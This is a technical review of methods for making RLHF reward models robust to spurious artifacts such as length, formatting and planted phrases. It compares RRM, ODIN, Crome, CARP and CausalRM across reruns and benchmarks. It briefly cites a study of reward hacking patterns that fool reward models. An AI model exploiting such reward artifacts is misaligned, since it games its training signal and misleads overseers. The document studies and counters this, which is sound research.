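The raw gain probably understates the improvement, because the judge is biased towards longer responses and the ordinary reward model selects them. The length-controlled gain depends on how well the regression removes that bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. An effect of that size couldn't account for the 19-point gain with DPO, but it could matter for smaller differences.

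The DPO policies were also tested on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model scores out of 10. The overall score rose from 7.27 to 8.31. Most of the improvement was in the second turn, where the score rose from 6.33 to 7.87, compared with 8.02 to 8.70 in the first.

### The missing untrained baseline

Liu and colleagues don't give a score for Gemma-2-9b-it before DPO, but *SimPO* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 51.1% and *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports 48.7%. Compared with these scores, DPO with the ordinary reward model seems to have made the policy 15 to 18 points worse, and DPO with RRM seems to have made it 1 to 4 points better. On this measure, most of the 19-point difference between the two policies is therefore a decline that RRM avoided.

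Both look better on raw win rate. *AlphaDPO* reports 36.5% for the untrained model, so DPO added about 5 points with the ordinary reward model and about 7 with RRM.

Comparisons between papers are rough because sampling settings can differ, and the two length-controlled figures for the same untrained model are 2.4 points apart. RRM's best-of-8 result of 47.68% is another reason for caution, because it's lower than both figures for a single response from the untrained model, and selecting from eight responses with a useful reward model should raise the score.

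DPO could also do much better with other labels. *SimPO* took up to five responses per UltraFeedback prompt from the same Gemma model, labelled them with the reward model ArmoRM, and reached 67.8% with DPO. *AlphaDPO* used that training data and reports 70.4%. RRM was a large improvement on its baseline, but it wasn't the best labeller available in 2024.

The two sizes of reward model also show how poorly RewardBench predicts the quality of a policy. The ordinary 9B model beats the ordinary 2B model by almost 10 points on RewardBench, yet its best-of-N policies have length-controlled win rates about 7 points lower. It selects responses of around 3,000 characters, compared with about 2,300 for the 2B model, so it may have learned the length bias more thoroughly. The 2B RRM improves its policies by 10 to 13 points despite gaining only 1.24 on RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for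 RLHF* (2024) also found, on a larger scale, that higher RewardBench scores among the top reward models went with worse results after training a policy.

### How much of the gain is length

ODIN is the comparison that helps most in answering this, because it targets length alone. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs for each response, a quality score and a length score. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to their sum and adds this term:

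|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

Lowering the term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's correlation with length towards 1. After training, the researchers discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

Liu and colleagues trained ODIN from Gemma-2-9b-it for one pass on the original 700,000 pairs, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Lichang Chen is an author of both papers, which makes a careless implementation less likely. They also trained an RRM without neutral pairs. The DPO results were:

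| Reward model | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Length | MT-Bench first turn | MT-Bench second turn | MT-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 | 8.02 | 6.33 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 | 8.66 | 8.13 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 | 8.70 | 7.87 | 8.31 |
| RRM without neutral pairs | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 | 8.65 | 8.21 | 8.44 |

ODIN, which corrects only for length bias, gets 14.8 of RRM's 19.0-point gain in length-controlled win rate. We would therefore expect removing length bias alone to produce about three quarters of RRM's gain. ODIN also scores slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench. RRM's clearest advantage is in raw win rate, where it is 6 points ahead of ODIN, which falls below even the ordinary reward model. Length may also explain some of this gap, since ODIN's responses are the shortest in the table.

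The remaining 4.2 points could come from the type of model, and not only from artifacts other than length, such as formatting. ODIN scores each response separately, while RRM reads both together, and Liu and colleagues chose pairwise models because they tend to perform better. Training a Bradley-Terry version of RRM on the same data would have settled this.

### The added pairs that do the work

Removing the neutral pairs lowers the length-controlled win rate by 0.76 points and the raw win rate by 0.07, but raises the overall MT-Bench score by 0.13. For comparison, *AlphaPO* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.39 points in the win rate of another DPO-trained Gemma 2 9B, which covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. The experiment gives no good reason to think that the neutral pairs helped the policy.

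This is hard to explain with the theory. Neutral pairs are the ones that push the prompt-free reward gap directly towards zero, and the length-everywhere model fails on them. If they removed the length bias, leaving them out should make the policy's responses longer. But the average length was 1,722 characters without them and 1,723 with them.

One explanation is that RRM learned from the ties only how to treat irrelevant responses, which DPO never compares. Another is that the non-contextual pairs, with the filter's help, had already corrected the length bias.

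The length figures for the training data make the second explanation plausible. In the original data, the chosen response is longer than the rejected one in about 60% of pairs. This imbalance comes mainly from Stanford Human Preferences, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which together supply 59% of the pairs in the table of sources and have longer chosen responses on average. In RRM's training data, the chosen response is longer about as often as it is shorter, and chosen and rejected responses have similar length distributions.

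Ties have no winner, so only the non-contextual pairs can have offset the original slant. The size of the offset depends on how many of them survived the filter, which Liu and colleagues don't report. If 280,000 did, or 10% of those the filter scored, an exact balance would require the shorter response to win in 75% of them. A reward model could learn from such pairs to penalize length directly, even if it never learned to separate artifacts from what the prompt asked.

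That would still be useful, but it differs from the benefit expected from the causal argument. This benefit would extend to other artifacts only if the ordinary model had overvalued them enough for the filter to select pairs that contradict them.

Without the count, we also can't tell whether the ablation is evidence against the idea that RRM benefits from the sheer amount of data. It would be if most of the surviving additions were neutral, because the RRM trained without them would have done just as well with far fewer pairs. If most were non-contextual, we can learn little about this from the ablation. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a model with neutral pairs alone, or report RewardBench scores for the model without neutral pairs.

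### Planting artifacts on purpose

Length is partly a sign of quality, which makes it hard to say how much weight a reward model should give it. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues used an artifact unrelated to quality. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones, then trained both types of reward model on the altered data.

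For the test, Gemma-2-9b-it wrote 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt. The researchers added the phrase to each response with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and counted how often the response that the reward model selected had it. The results are easiest to judge against two extremes, which follow from the design. A reward model that is indifferent to the phrase would select it at the rate at which the researchers added it. One that always prefers the phrase would select it whenever at least one response has it:

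| Responses with the phrase | Selected if indifferent | Selected if always preferred, N = 8 | Selected if always preferred, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. Liu and colleagues show this in a graph and conclude that RRM is more robust.

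The phrase loses its value because of how the pairs are constructed. In the original data, a response that starts with it always wins. In the full set of 15 pairs per triple, before filtering, the same response wins its original pair and four non-contextual pairs, loses four others as a mismatched response, and ties six times. If a tie counts as half a win, it scores 8 out of 15, ignoring the few pairs in which both responses have the phrase. The best prediction for a reward model that used only the phrase would therefore be a 53% chance of winning, or a reward gap of 0.13.

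The result is also the best evidence in the paper that real networks carry over at least part of the correction to responses that answer the prompt. In the original pairs, both responses answer the prompt, and the phrase still predicts the winner perfectly. A reward model could therefore have kept the whole bonus for relevant responses and dropped it only for irrelevant ones, like the length-on-topic model. Gemma wrote every test response for the prompt it appeared under, so such a model would have selected the phrase as often as the ordinary reward model did, but RRM selected it less often.

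In a second test, the researchers put 10% of the chosen responses entirely in bold type, then added an emoji to the end of a random 10%. They tested the reward models only on the emoji, again at rates from 5% to 50%, and RRM was again more robust. The test shows that a second artifact in the training data doesn't prevent the correction, but it doesn't show that RRM ignores bold type.

All of these artifacts are fixed strings or simple formatting, placed at random. This is the easiest case for the method because the artifacts are unrelated to quality or to the prompt. Reward models also have harder problems. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking and found severe failures on some patterns. Its analysis suggests that isolated surface cues explain such failures poorly.

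### Other explanations for the results

Besides using mismatched responses, RRM trains on 3.4 times as many pairs as the ordinary reward model, and a filter selected the new pairs to correct the first model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that one pass through the data worked best, which suggests that the ordinary model wouldn't have caught up by training longer on the same pairs. That result doesn't show whether adding new pairs would have helped it, though.

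The following controls would separate the explanations:

| Possible reason for RRM's advantage | Control |
|---|---|
| More training pairs | An ordinary reward model with 1.7 million more ordinary pairs |
| Selection of pairs that the first model got wrong | An RRM with 1.7 million additions picked at random |
| Balanced lengths | An ordinary reward model trained on original pairs resampled to remove the length slant |
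| Chance | Several training runs of each reward model |

The third control would be the easiest to run, since it needs no new data, and ODIN's results suggest that it might recover much of the gain. The largest differences are probably not due to chance, since they appear at both model sizes and with both kinds of policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the approach worked. But the smaller differences, including the 4.2 points over ODIN, have no error margins.

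Only language models judged the policies' responses. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether RRM relies more on the prompt than the ordinary reward model does, for example with similar prompts. Without such a test, the higher win rates and shorter responses could equally well result from a reward model that relies more on the prompt or from one that has only stopped overvaluing length.

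## Repeat experiments and competing methods

Three research groups have trained their own versions of RRM, each as a baseline for a competing method. None of them had a reason to overstate RRM's performance, so the improvements they found over ordinary reward models are more convincing than RRM's losses to their own methods.

### RRM on other data and models

Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on UltraFeedback, starting from three language models and using both types of reward model. Mao and colleagues trained it on 300,000 pairs from the original experiments' dataset, and separately on Stanford Human Preferences. Lu and colleagues used 70,000 pairs from the original dataset and adapted RRM to the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives average scores on RewardBench, followed by the change in three of its categories from the ordinary model to RRM.

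| Training data | Starting model and type | Ordinary | RRM | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
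| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
| Original mixture, 300,000 pairs | Llama-3-8B | 72 | 77 | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Original mixture, 300,000 pairs | Mistral-7B | 66 | 70 | +3 | +5 | +1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Llama-3-8B | 63 | 67 | +6 | +8 | +2 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Mistral-7B | 55 | 58 | +4 | +3 | −1 |
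| Original mixture, 70,000 pairs | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 75.50 | 75.51 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |
| Original mixture, 70,000 pairs | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 83.09 | 84.38 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

RRM has the higher average in all twelve comparisons, although one of the differences is only 0.01 points. The largest gain, 12.5 points for the pairwise 2B model, is mostly due to the baseline failing, since the ordinary model scored below chance on Reasoning.

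Chat Hard is the only one of the three categories that improves every time, and it is also the closest to RRM's training data. Many of its pairs come from the LLMBar test set, in which the worse response is often a polished answer to a similar but different instruction. A reward model trained to reject mismatched responses should do well on these pairs, whether or not it has become better at comparing two on-topic responses.

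The reruns make it seem less likely that the method generally lowers Reasoning scores, as it did in the original experiments. Reasoning rises in ten of the twelve reruns, including all four on the original mixture of datasets. If dilution of the reasoning data caused the original loss, as suggested earlier, it should have lowered scores in those four reruns too. One difference is that the original 9B baseline already scored 94.58 on Reasoning and had little room to improve, while the baselines in those four reruns scored between 66 and 83.

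The effect on safety is the least predictable. The large drops in safety that Lu and colleagues report may come partly from their adaptation, which penalizes the squared reward gap on ties. But non-contextual pairs could also cause such drops by themselves, because they favour responses that are specific to their prompt. A detailed answer to a harmful request is much more specific than a refusal such as "I can't help with that", which fits hundreds of prompts.

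Some of the baselines are weak. Mao and colleagues' ordinary Llama-3-8B model averages 72, while the pairwise model that RLHFlow trained from an 8B Llama 3 on the full dataset averages 87.2. But RRM also improves a stronger baseline. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 queries from Skywork's preference data, the ordinary model averaged 85.4 and RRM 88.6, with gains in all four categories. Using Skywork's data instead of the same amount of UltraFeedback raised the ordinary model's average by 6.6 points, about twice the gain from adding RRM's pairs.

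### Relevance, facts and length

RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, gives a clearer picture of what RRM learns. Srivastava and colleagues report these scores for their Gemma-2-9B models:

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 58.59 | 75.15 | +16.56 |
| Precise instruction following | 33.75 | 37.50 | +3.75 |
| Safety | 54.89 | 57.33 | +2.44 |
| Math | 63.93 | 66.12 | +2.19 |
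| Ties | 77.94 | 79.90 | +1.96 |
| Factuality | 58.74 | 55.79 | −2.95 |
| Average | 57.97 | 61.97 | +4.00 |

Focus, which tests whether a reward model prefers good on-topic answers, accounts for 2.8 of the 4 points. Factuality falls, which fits the earlier calculation for non-contextual pairs alone, where a true and a false answer could earn equal rewards.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested both models on the RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is shorter than the incorrect one. When the difference is at least 20 tokens, the ordinary model is right on 65.25% of the pairs and RRM on 68.60%. When it is at least 100 tokens, the ordinary model is right on 63.54% and RRM on 67.74%. In both cases, RRM removes only about a tenth of the errors. The test also measures skills unrelated to length, because a short correct response may be a refusal or a concise solution to a mathematics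 problem.

### Smaller gains for policies

In the original experiments, DPO with RRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 19 points and made responses much shorter. Repeat experiments did not reproduce effects that large. Mao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the policy and trained reward models on Stanford Human Preferences; the length-controlled win rate rose from 30.5% to 39.5%. Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B; the win rate rose from 52.4% to 56.2%, and the average response length increased from 3,572 to 3,774 characters.

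The raw win rate rose much more consistently, by 2.2 points in the original experiment, 2.1 in Mao and colleagues' and 1.9 in Srivastava and colleagues'. The size of RRM's advantage after length correction seems to depend on how badly the ordinary reward model inflated length. RRM's own effect on length may depend on which pairs its filter keeps, because the recipe doesn't set how strongly those pairs favour shorter responses.

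ODIN, which had achieved most of RRM's gain in the original experiments, did even less well under new conditions. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, it halved response length and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 41.5%.

RRM shows little benefit in best-of-N. Mao and colleagues found a higher length-controlled win rate at N = 32 (41.1% against 35.8%), but the raw win rate changed by no more than the variation between runs, and at N = 4 it fell from 42.5% to 38.4%. Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses selected by their own reward model with those selected by each baseline. At N = 32, their model won 44.8% of comparisons and lost 21.9% against the ordinary model, and won 45.5% and lost 22.0% against RRM. If RRM had selected noticeably better responses than the ordinary model, their model should have beaten it less often.

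### Adding rewrites that change one quality

Crome, the method that did best in those comparisons, combines irrelevant-query ties with pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one real quality of a response. It has a higher RewardBench average than RRM in all six of Srivastava and colleagues' settings. The last three columns show the change from RRM to Crome.

| Starting model and type | RRM | Crome | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
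|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 82.54 | 87.84 | +1.25 | +12.44 | +7.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 83.46 | 85.46 | −3.32 | +10.92 | +1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 82.04 | 83.15 | −3.07 | +6.96 | +1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 78.20 | 80.81 | −0.99 | +6.49 | +6.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 66.23 | 70.69 | +6.25 | +7.50 | +6.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 66.95 | 72.45 | +4.28 | +9.93 | +10.03 |

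These figures are from the paper's ICLR 2026 version. In the June 2025 version, the largest gains over RRM were 5.4 points on average (now 5.3), 13.2 in Safety (now 12.4) and 7.2 in Reasoning (now 7.1). The figures probably changed because the newer table averages three training runs for the 9B models. The standard deviation of the pairwise averages is about 0.1 for both methods, so the lead in the pairwise setting is not due to chance.

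Crome's advantage over RRM is almost entirely in Safety and Reasoning. It scores lower than RRM on Chat Hard in three of the six settings, which makes sense because it omits the pairs that compare a matched response with a mismatched one. On pairs where the correct response is shorter, Crome reaches 83%, far above RRM, but some of that lead probably comes from better judgments about safety and reasoning rather than from ignoring length.

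In the comparison with RRM, Crome also has more information to learn from, because RRM rearranges existing data while Crome adds information about good answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma 3 27B to write the responses, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They argue that Crome doesn't merely copy the language model that writes its data, because the trained reward model scores higher on RewardBench than that language model does when judging directly (87.9 against 85.0 for Gemini). That rules out pure copying, but much of Crome's improvement could still come from the language model.

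RRM still scores lower than Crome when given more data. With 50% more training examples, RRM averaged 82.55, compared with 82.53 without them. Crome scored 85.95 even when trained on two thirds of its usual data.

### Which ties helped

Srivastava and colleagues trained versions of Crome with irrelevant-query ties and with the two kinds of tie that keep the original question, paraphrased and content-aligned. In a content-aligned tie, the rejected response is rewritten to match the chosen one's content. The table gives each version's lead over RRM in percentage points for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model. The reWordBench benchmark contains reworded and reformatted RewardBench cases.

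| Ties added to the rewrites | RewardBench | Chat Hard only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant-query | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrased | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Content-aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant-query and content-aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

In Srivastava and colleagues' charts, paraphrased and content-aligned ties make no real difference on RewardBench, and irrelevant-query ties seem to lower the reWordBench score by a point. They nevertheless write that every version with ties beats the one without.

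Irrelevant-query ties raise the RewardBench average by about 2 points over no ties, and nearly all of that comes from a 7.7-point gain on Chat Hard. This is better evidence for ties than the original RRM experiments, in which removing neutral pairs hardly changed the policy. The result is still compatible with the length-on-topic model described earlier, which rewards length only in relevant responses. In the LLMBar pairs the polished response is off-topic, so a reward model that stops rewarding polish in off-topic responses will do better on them even if it is still biased toward polish in on-topic ones.

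Content-aligned ties address that remaining bias directly, because both responses answer the question. As expected, they lead on reWordBench, which also varies the wording of relevant responses. They lower the Reasoning score by 2.5 points, perhaps because a rewrite that fails to preserve a correct solution is wrongly labeled a tie. Combining the two kinds of ties gives most of the benefit of each. The natural next experiment would be to combine irrelevant-query ties with both RRM's non-contextual pairs and Crome's rewrites, which none of the versions does.

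### Choosing which original pairs to train on

Mao and colleagues leave the data as it is and change the order of training. Their method postpones pairs with a large prompt-free gap, the part of the reward gap that stays the same when the prompt changes. The gap counts as positive when it favours the chosen response. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a preference triple and compute its prompt-free gap with the current reward model.
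2. If the gap is below a threshold, put the triple in the batch. If not, return it to the dataset, up to a limited number of times.
3. When the batch is full, update the model on it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Sort all the gaps from step 1 into a low and a high cluster, and find the boundary between them.
5. Move the threshold a little towards that boundary.

The threshold starts at 0. Suppose it has risen to 1.0 and the latest gaps are −1, 0, 3 and 4. These gaps form two clusters with means of −0.5 and 3.5, so the boundary between them is 1.5. With a weight of 0.9 on the old threshold, the new one is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05. Changing the clustering method or the weight moved the RewardBench average by at most 2 points.

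A "small" gap here means a low one, so large negative values count as small. For example, if a reward model gives 2 points for bold type, a pair with a bold chosen response and a plain rejected one has a prompt-free gap of 2, and the model doesn't train on the pair yet. If the plain response was chosen instead, the gap is −2 and the model trains on the pair immediately. The batches therefore fill with exceptions to whatever shortcut the model has learned, without anyone having to identify the shortcut.

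This only works if the data contains exceptions. If every response that opens with a certain phrase is the chosen one, all the pairs with that phrase are biased in the same direction, and postponing them only delays the problem. RRM handles that case better because it creates new pairs in which the response with the phrase is the rejected one.

The RewardBench averages for Llama-3-8B are 0.72 for the ordinary model, 0.77 for RRM and 0.82 for this method. For Mistral-7B they are 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75. With Stanford Human Preferences as training data, the lead over RRM is again 5 to 6 points. The averages have standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04 over three runs, so the consistent lead across four settings is more convincing than any single difference. On the dataset with added requests for short or long responses, the method also repaired most of the damage, averaging 51.6 compared with 46.4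 for ordinary training.

With DPO, the advantage over RRM nearly disappears. The length-controlled win rate is 40.6%, against 39.5% for RRM, and this difference is within the variation between runs. The difference is larger in best-of-32, at 44.7% against 41.1%.

Mao and colleagues argue that their method leads because RRM's artificial pairs disturb the preferences it learns from real ones, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that their method concentrates on hard examples. A pair with a low prompt-free gap often has a low total gap too, which means the model currently gets it wrong. Selecting pairs by the total gap would have been a simple control, but they don't report one.

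### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues also keep the original pairs, but their method, CARP, adds a measure of relevance to the loss. The measure is the error of the decoder described earlier, which reconstructs the prompt from the response.

They represent each response with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text through a small number of active features, here 192. A linear decoder then predicts Llama-3-8B's internal representation of the prompt from those features. For training, they used 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from other language models. The four responses share a prompt but differ in style, so the decoder predicts best by relying on what they have in common. The prediction error, s, is low when the prompt's representation can be predicted accurately from the response.

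The decoder then stays fixed while the reward model trains on this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k [ s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ] )

The constant k sets the strength of the signal. Suppose the reward gap is 1. In ordinary training, the gradient widening the gap has size 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If the chosen response fits the prompt better and the added term is −1, the gap plus the term is 0 and the gradient rises to 0.5. If the chosen response fits worse and the term is +1, the gradient drops to 0.12. The reward model therefore learns more from pairs where the preferred response is also the more relevant one. For an ideal model, the resulting reward is the ordinary reward minus k times s.

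That is close to what a reward model learns from RRM's non-contextual pairs alone, and it has the same weaknesses. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a false but topical response can get a low error, and that a good refusal can look off-topic. They turn off the added term when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set amount, which affects about 7% of the training pairs.

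| Starting model and method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Average weighted by number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 75.50 | 72.46 |
| 2B RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 | 75.51 |
| 2B CARP | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 76.63 | 74.54 |
| 9B ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.09 | 83.22 |
| 9B RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 84.38 | 85.93 |
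| 9B CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 85.42 | 86.83 |

CARP and RRM perform about equally well in this comparison. CARP loses much less on Safety, but RRM gains more on Reasoning, and which method scores higher overall for the 2B model depends on how the categories are averaged. The comparison slightly favours CARP because CARP's results are for the best-performing value of k, while RRM used the settings recommended in its paper.

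A further test used responses rewritten to be longer, shorter, or longer and slightly off-topic. When both responses were long, the ordinary 9B model preferred the on-topic one only 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for CARP. CARP also had almost no preference between long and short versions with the same content. Lu and colleagues didn't run RRM on these pairs, although they would have been a good test of whether RRM's length correction applies to relevant responses.

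### Separating the reward model's internal representation

CausalRM is designed to remove artifacts inside the reward model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the language model's representation of a prompt and response into two parts and calculate the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the other part, and training alters that part to make the predictor fail. A decoder must be able to rebuild the full representation from both parts, so the model can't discard information.

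CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 to 2.6 points higher than an ordinary reward model's on mathematics and dialogue. Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. The ordinary model then lost 11.4 points on test pairs from the same source, and CausalRM lost 1.7. Their main comparison doesn't include RRM, which was tested with the same phrase in a different set-up.

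The loss does not obviously explain this success. An artifact that predicts the preference label is useful to the part that produces the reward, and the other part is trained not to contain it. The reward part is discouraged from keeping the artifact mainly by a penalty on how much information it holds. CausalRM's training never pairs a response with a different prompt, so it provides no direct evidence about which predictive features depend on what the prompt asked.

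### Comparing responses that keep their own prompts

Some methods compare responses to different prompts without mismatching anything. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, study such cross-prompt comparisons. A judge might decide whether "Ten minutes, counted from when the water boils..." answers the egg question better than "It is Canberra." answers the question about Australia. The loss becomes:

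loss = −log σ( r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) )

Each response is scored with the prompt it was written for, so both can be good and the label reflects a judgment of quality. In a non-contextual pair, the label depends only on which response was taken from another prompt.

The two kinds of data also have different effects on the model. Ordinary training leaves a constant free for each prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons fix these constants, so the scores can show whether one prompt received a better answer than another. But because every response still appears only with its own prompt, a model could in principle fit all the labels while ignoring the prompts. Sun and colleagues found that cross-prompt comparisons improved reward models, particularly when the available responses to a single prompt were very similar. This result supports using more varied comparisons, but it isn't evidence about whether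 mismatched responses help.

### Mismatched instructions for robot videos

A reward model for robots watches a video and scores how well the robot carried out an instruction. Collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes, so a model trained on them could learn to give a high score to any smooth, competent movement. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failures by keeping a successful video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf becomes a failed attempt to put the cup in the sink. The dataset also includes successful videos cut off early, as examples of partial progress.

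This is the same idea as replacing the question above a response, but the new instructions suit the scene in the video, so they resemble similar prompts more than random ones. The label is also easier to defend, because a cup on the shelf is plainly not in the sink, whereas one response can often answer two different chat prompts. Lee and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a real robot and got better results than with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a larger company's general model for robotics. That result is for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show how much the changed instructions contributed.

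### Requirements, costs and results

| Method | What it needs | Main extra cost | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Preference triples | A first reward model to filter pairs, and about 3.4 times as much training data | Higher RewardBench average than ordinary training in reruns by three groups, with the most consistent gain on Chat Hard |
| Crome | Preference triples and a capable language model to write new responses | About $120 for 600,000 rewrites, and about 3.5 times as much training data | 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM on RewardBench, mainly in Safety and Reasoning |
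| Postponing pairs with a large prompt-free gap | Preference triples that include exceptions to the artifact | Scoring both responses under a sample of prompts throughout training | 5 to 6 points above RRM on RewardBench, but about equal after DPO |
| CARP | Several responses per prompt and a sparse autoencoder | Under an hour on one GPU to train the decoder, plus tuning k | About 1 point above RRM on the unweighted RewardBench average |
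| CausalRM | Preference triples | Extra network parts and four loss weights to tune | 1.7 to 2.6 points above an ordinary reward model |
| Cross-prompt comparisons | Judgments between answers to different prompts | New labels | Better reward models when responses to the same prompt are too alike |
| RoboReward | Robot videos with instructions | Writing and checking new instructions | Better robot training than with a general robotics model |

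## Qualities that do not depend on the prompt

Under RRM's labels, everything that a reward model could judge without the prompt counts as an artifact. That is mostly right for length and bold type. But a response can also be dangerous, false, garbled or illogical whatever the prompt, and a reward model should score it lower for that. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to their assumption that preference depends purely on the prompt-related signal, such as that a responsible AI should always be safe.

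### A dangerous winner and a dangerous tie

Suppose the running example also contains a triple about a slow bathroom drain. The chosen response is "Pour in hot water and washing-up liquid, then use a plunger." The rejected one is "Mix bleach with vinegar and pour it in." That mixture gives off chlorine gas, so the rejected response is dangerous under any prompt. Shuffling can produce these two pairs:

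| Type | Prompt | Response | Competing response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contextual | Slow drain | Mix bleach with vinegar... | Ten minutes, counted from... | Mix bleach wins |
| Neutral | Apology | Mix bleach with vinegar... | Pour in hot water... | Tie |

The egg response doesn't help someone with a blocked drain, but it can't hurt them. But the non-contextual pair trains the reward model to prefer the dangerous advice because it is on-topic. In the neutral pair, neither response is an apology, but someone who reads the first one might still try what it suggests. Liu and colleagues name both kinds of error.

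The dangerous response scores 7 out of 15 over the full set of pairs, by the same count used for the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:". A reward model that scored responses only on whether their content was dangerous would therefore learn a gap of just 0.13 against the dangerous response. The recipe treats every feature of a response the same way, whether or not the feature matters.

The filter doesn't remove this tie, because it keeps ties on which an ordinary reward model has a clear preference. An ordinary model that has learned to avoid dangerous advice will have a clear and correct preference here.

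The harm these labels do depends on how far training on irrelevant responses carries over to relevant ones. If the network treats the two cases separately, it can keep preferring safe answers to the drain question, but it can also keep its length bias there. If it uses one rule for both, the ties weaken both preferences. Suppose the safe response wins 95% of the original pairs in which only one response is safe, and there are two ties for each such pair. With one shared rule, the gap in favour of safety falls by 79%, from 2.94 to 0.62. In the same set-up, the length gap fell by about two thirds. A real network may represent danger and length differently, but the method gives no reason to expect that only the unwanted preference will shrink.

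The objection also applies to related methods. Srivastava and colleagues argue that once two responses are paired with an unrelated question, the qualities that separated them no longer matter. This is true of completeness, which depends on what the user asked, but not of accuracy, since a false claim about greenhouse gases is still false under a question about programming. Mao and colleagues' method postpones training on pairs whose chosen response has a large advantage under every prompt. A reward model that gives dangerous text low scores under every prompt would produce such an advantage in many safety pairs, so training would reach them later.

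### Whether the experiments show the damage

Liu and colleagues use this idea to explain their 2B model's weaker results, suggesting that the "context-free nature of reasoning and safety" limited RRM. But that model's Safety score didn't fall, so only the drop in Reasoning needs explaining.

The twelve reruns by other groups fit the explanation poorly. The Safety score fell in only four, and the Reasoning score mostly rose. In Lu and colleagues' two reruns, Safety fell sharply while Reasoning rose by almost as much. If the added pairs generally erased qualities that don't depend on the prompt, both scores should have fallen, because a reader can often spot invalid reasoning without seeing the question.

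Mislabelled safety data alone can't explain the drops in Safety, because Safety rose when Mao and colleagues used a larger sample of the same mixture of datasets. Lu and colleagues' heavier penalty on ties may be part of the reason, since it would also apply to ties between a safe and a dangerous response. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. In Srivastava and colleagues' 9B reruns, Safety fell for pairwise models and rose for Bradley-Terry models, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's Safety score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over three training runs.

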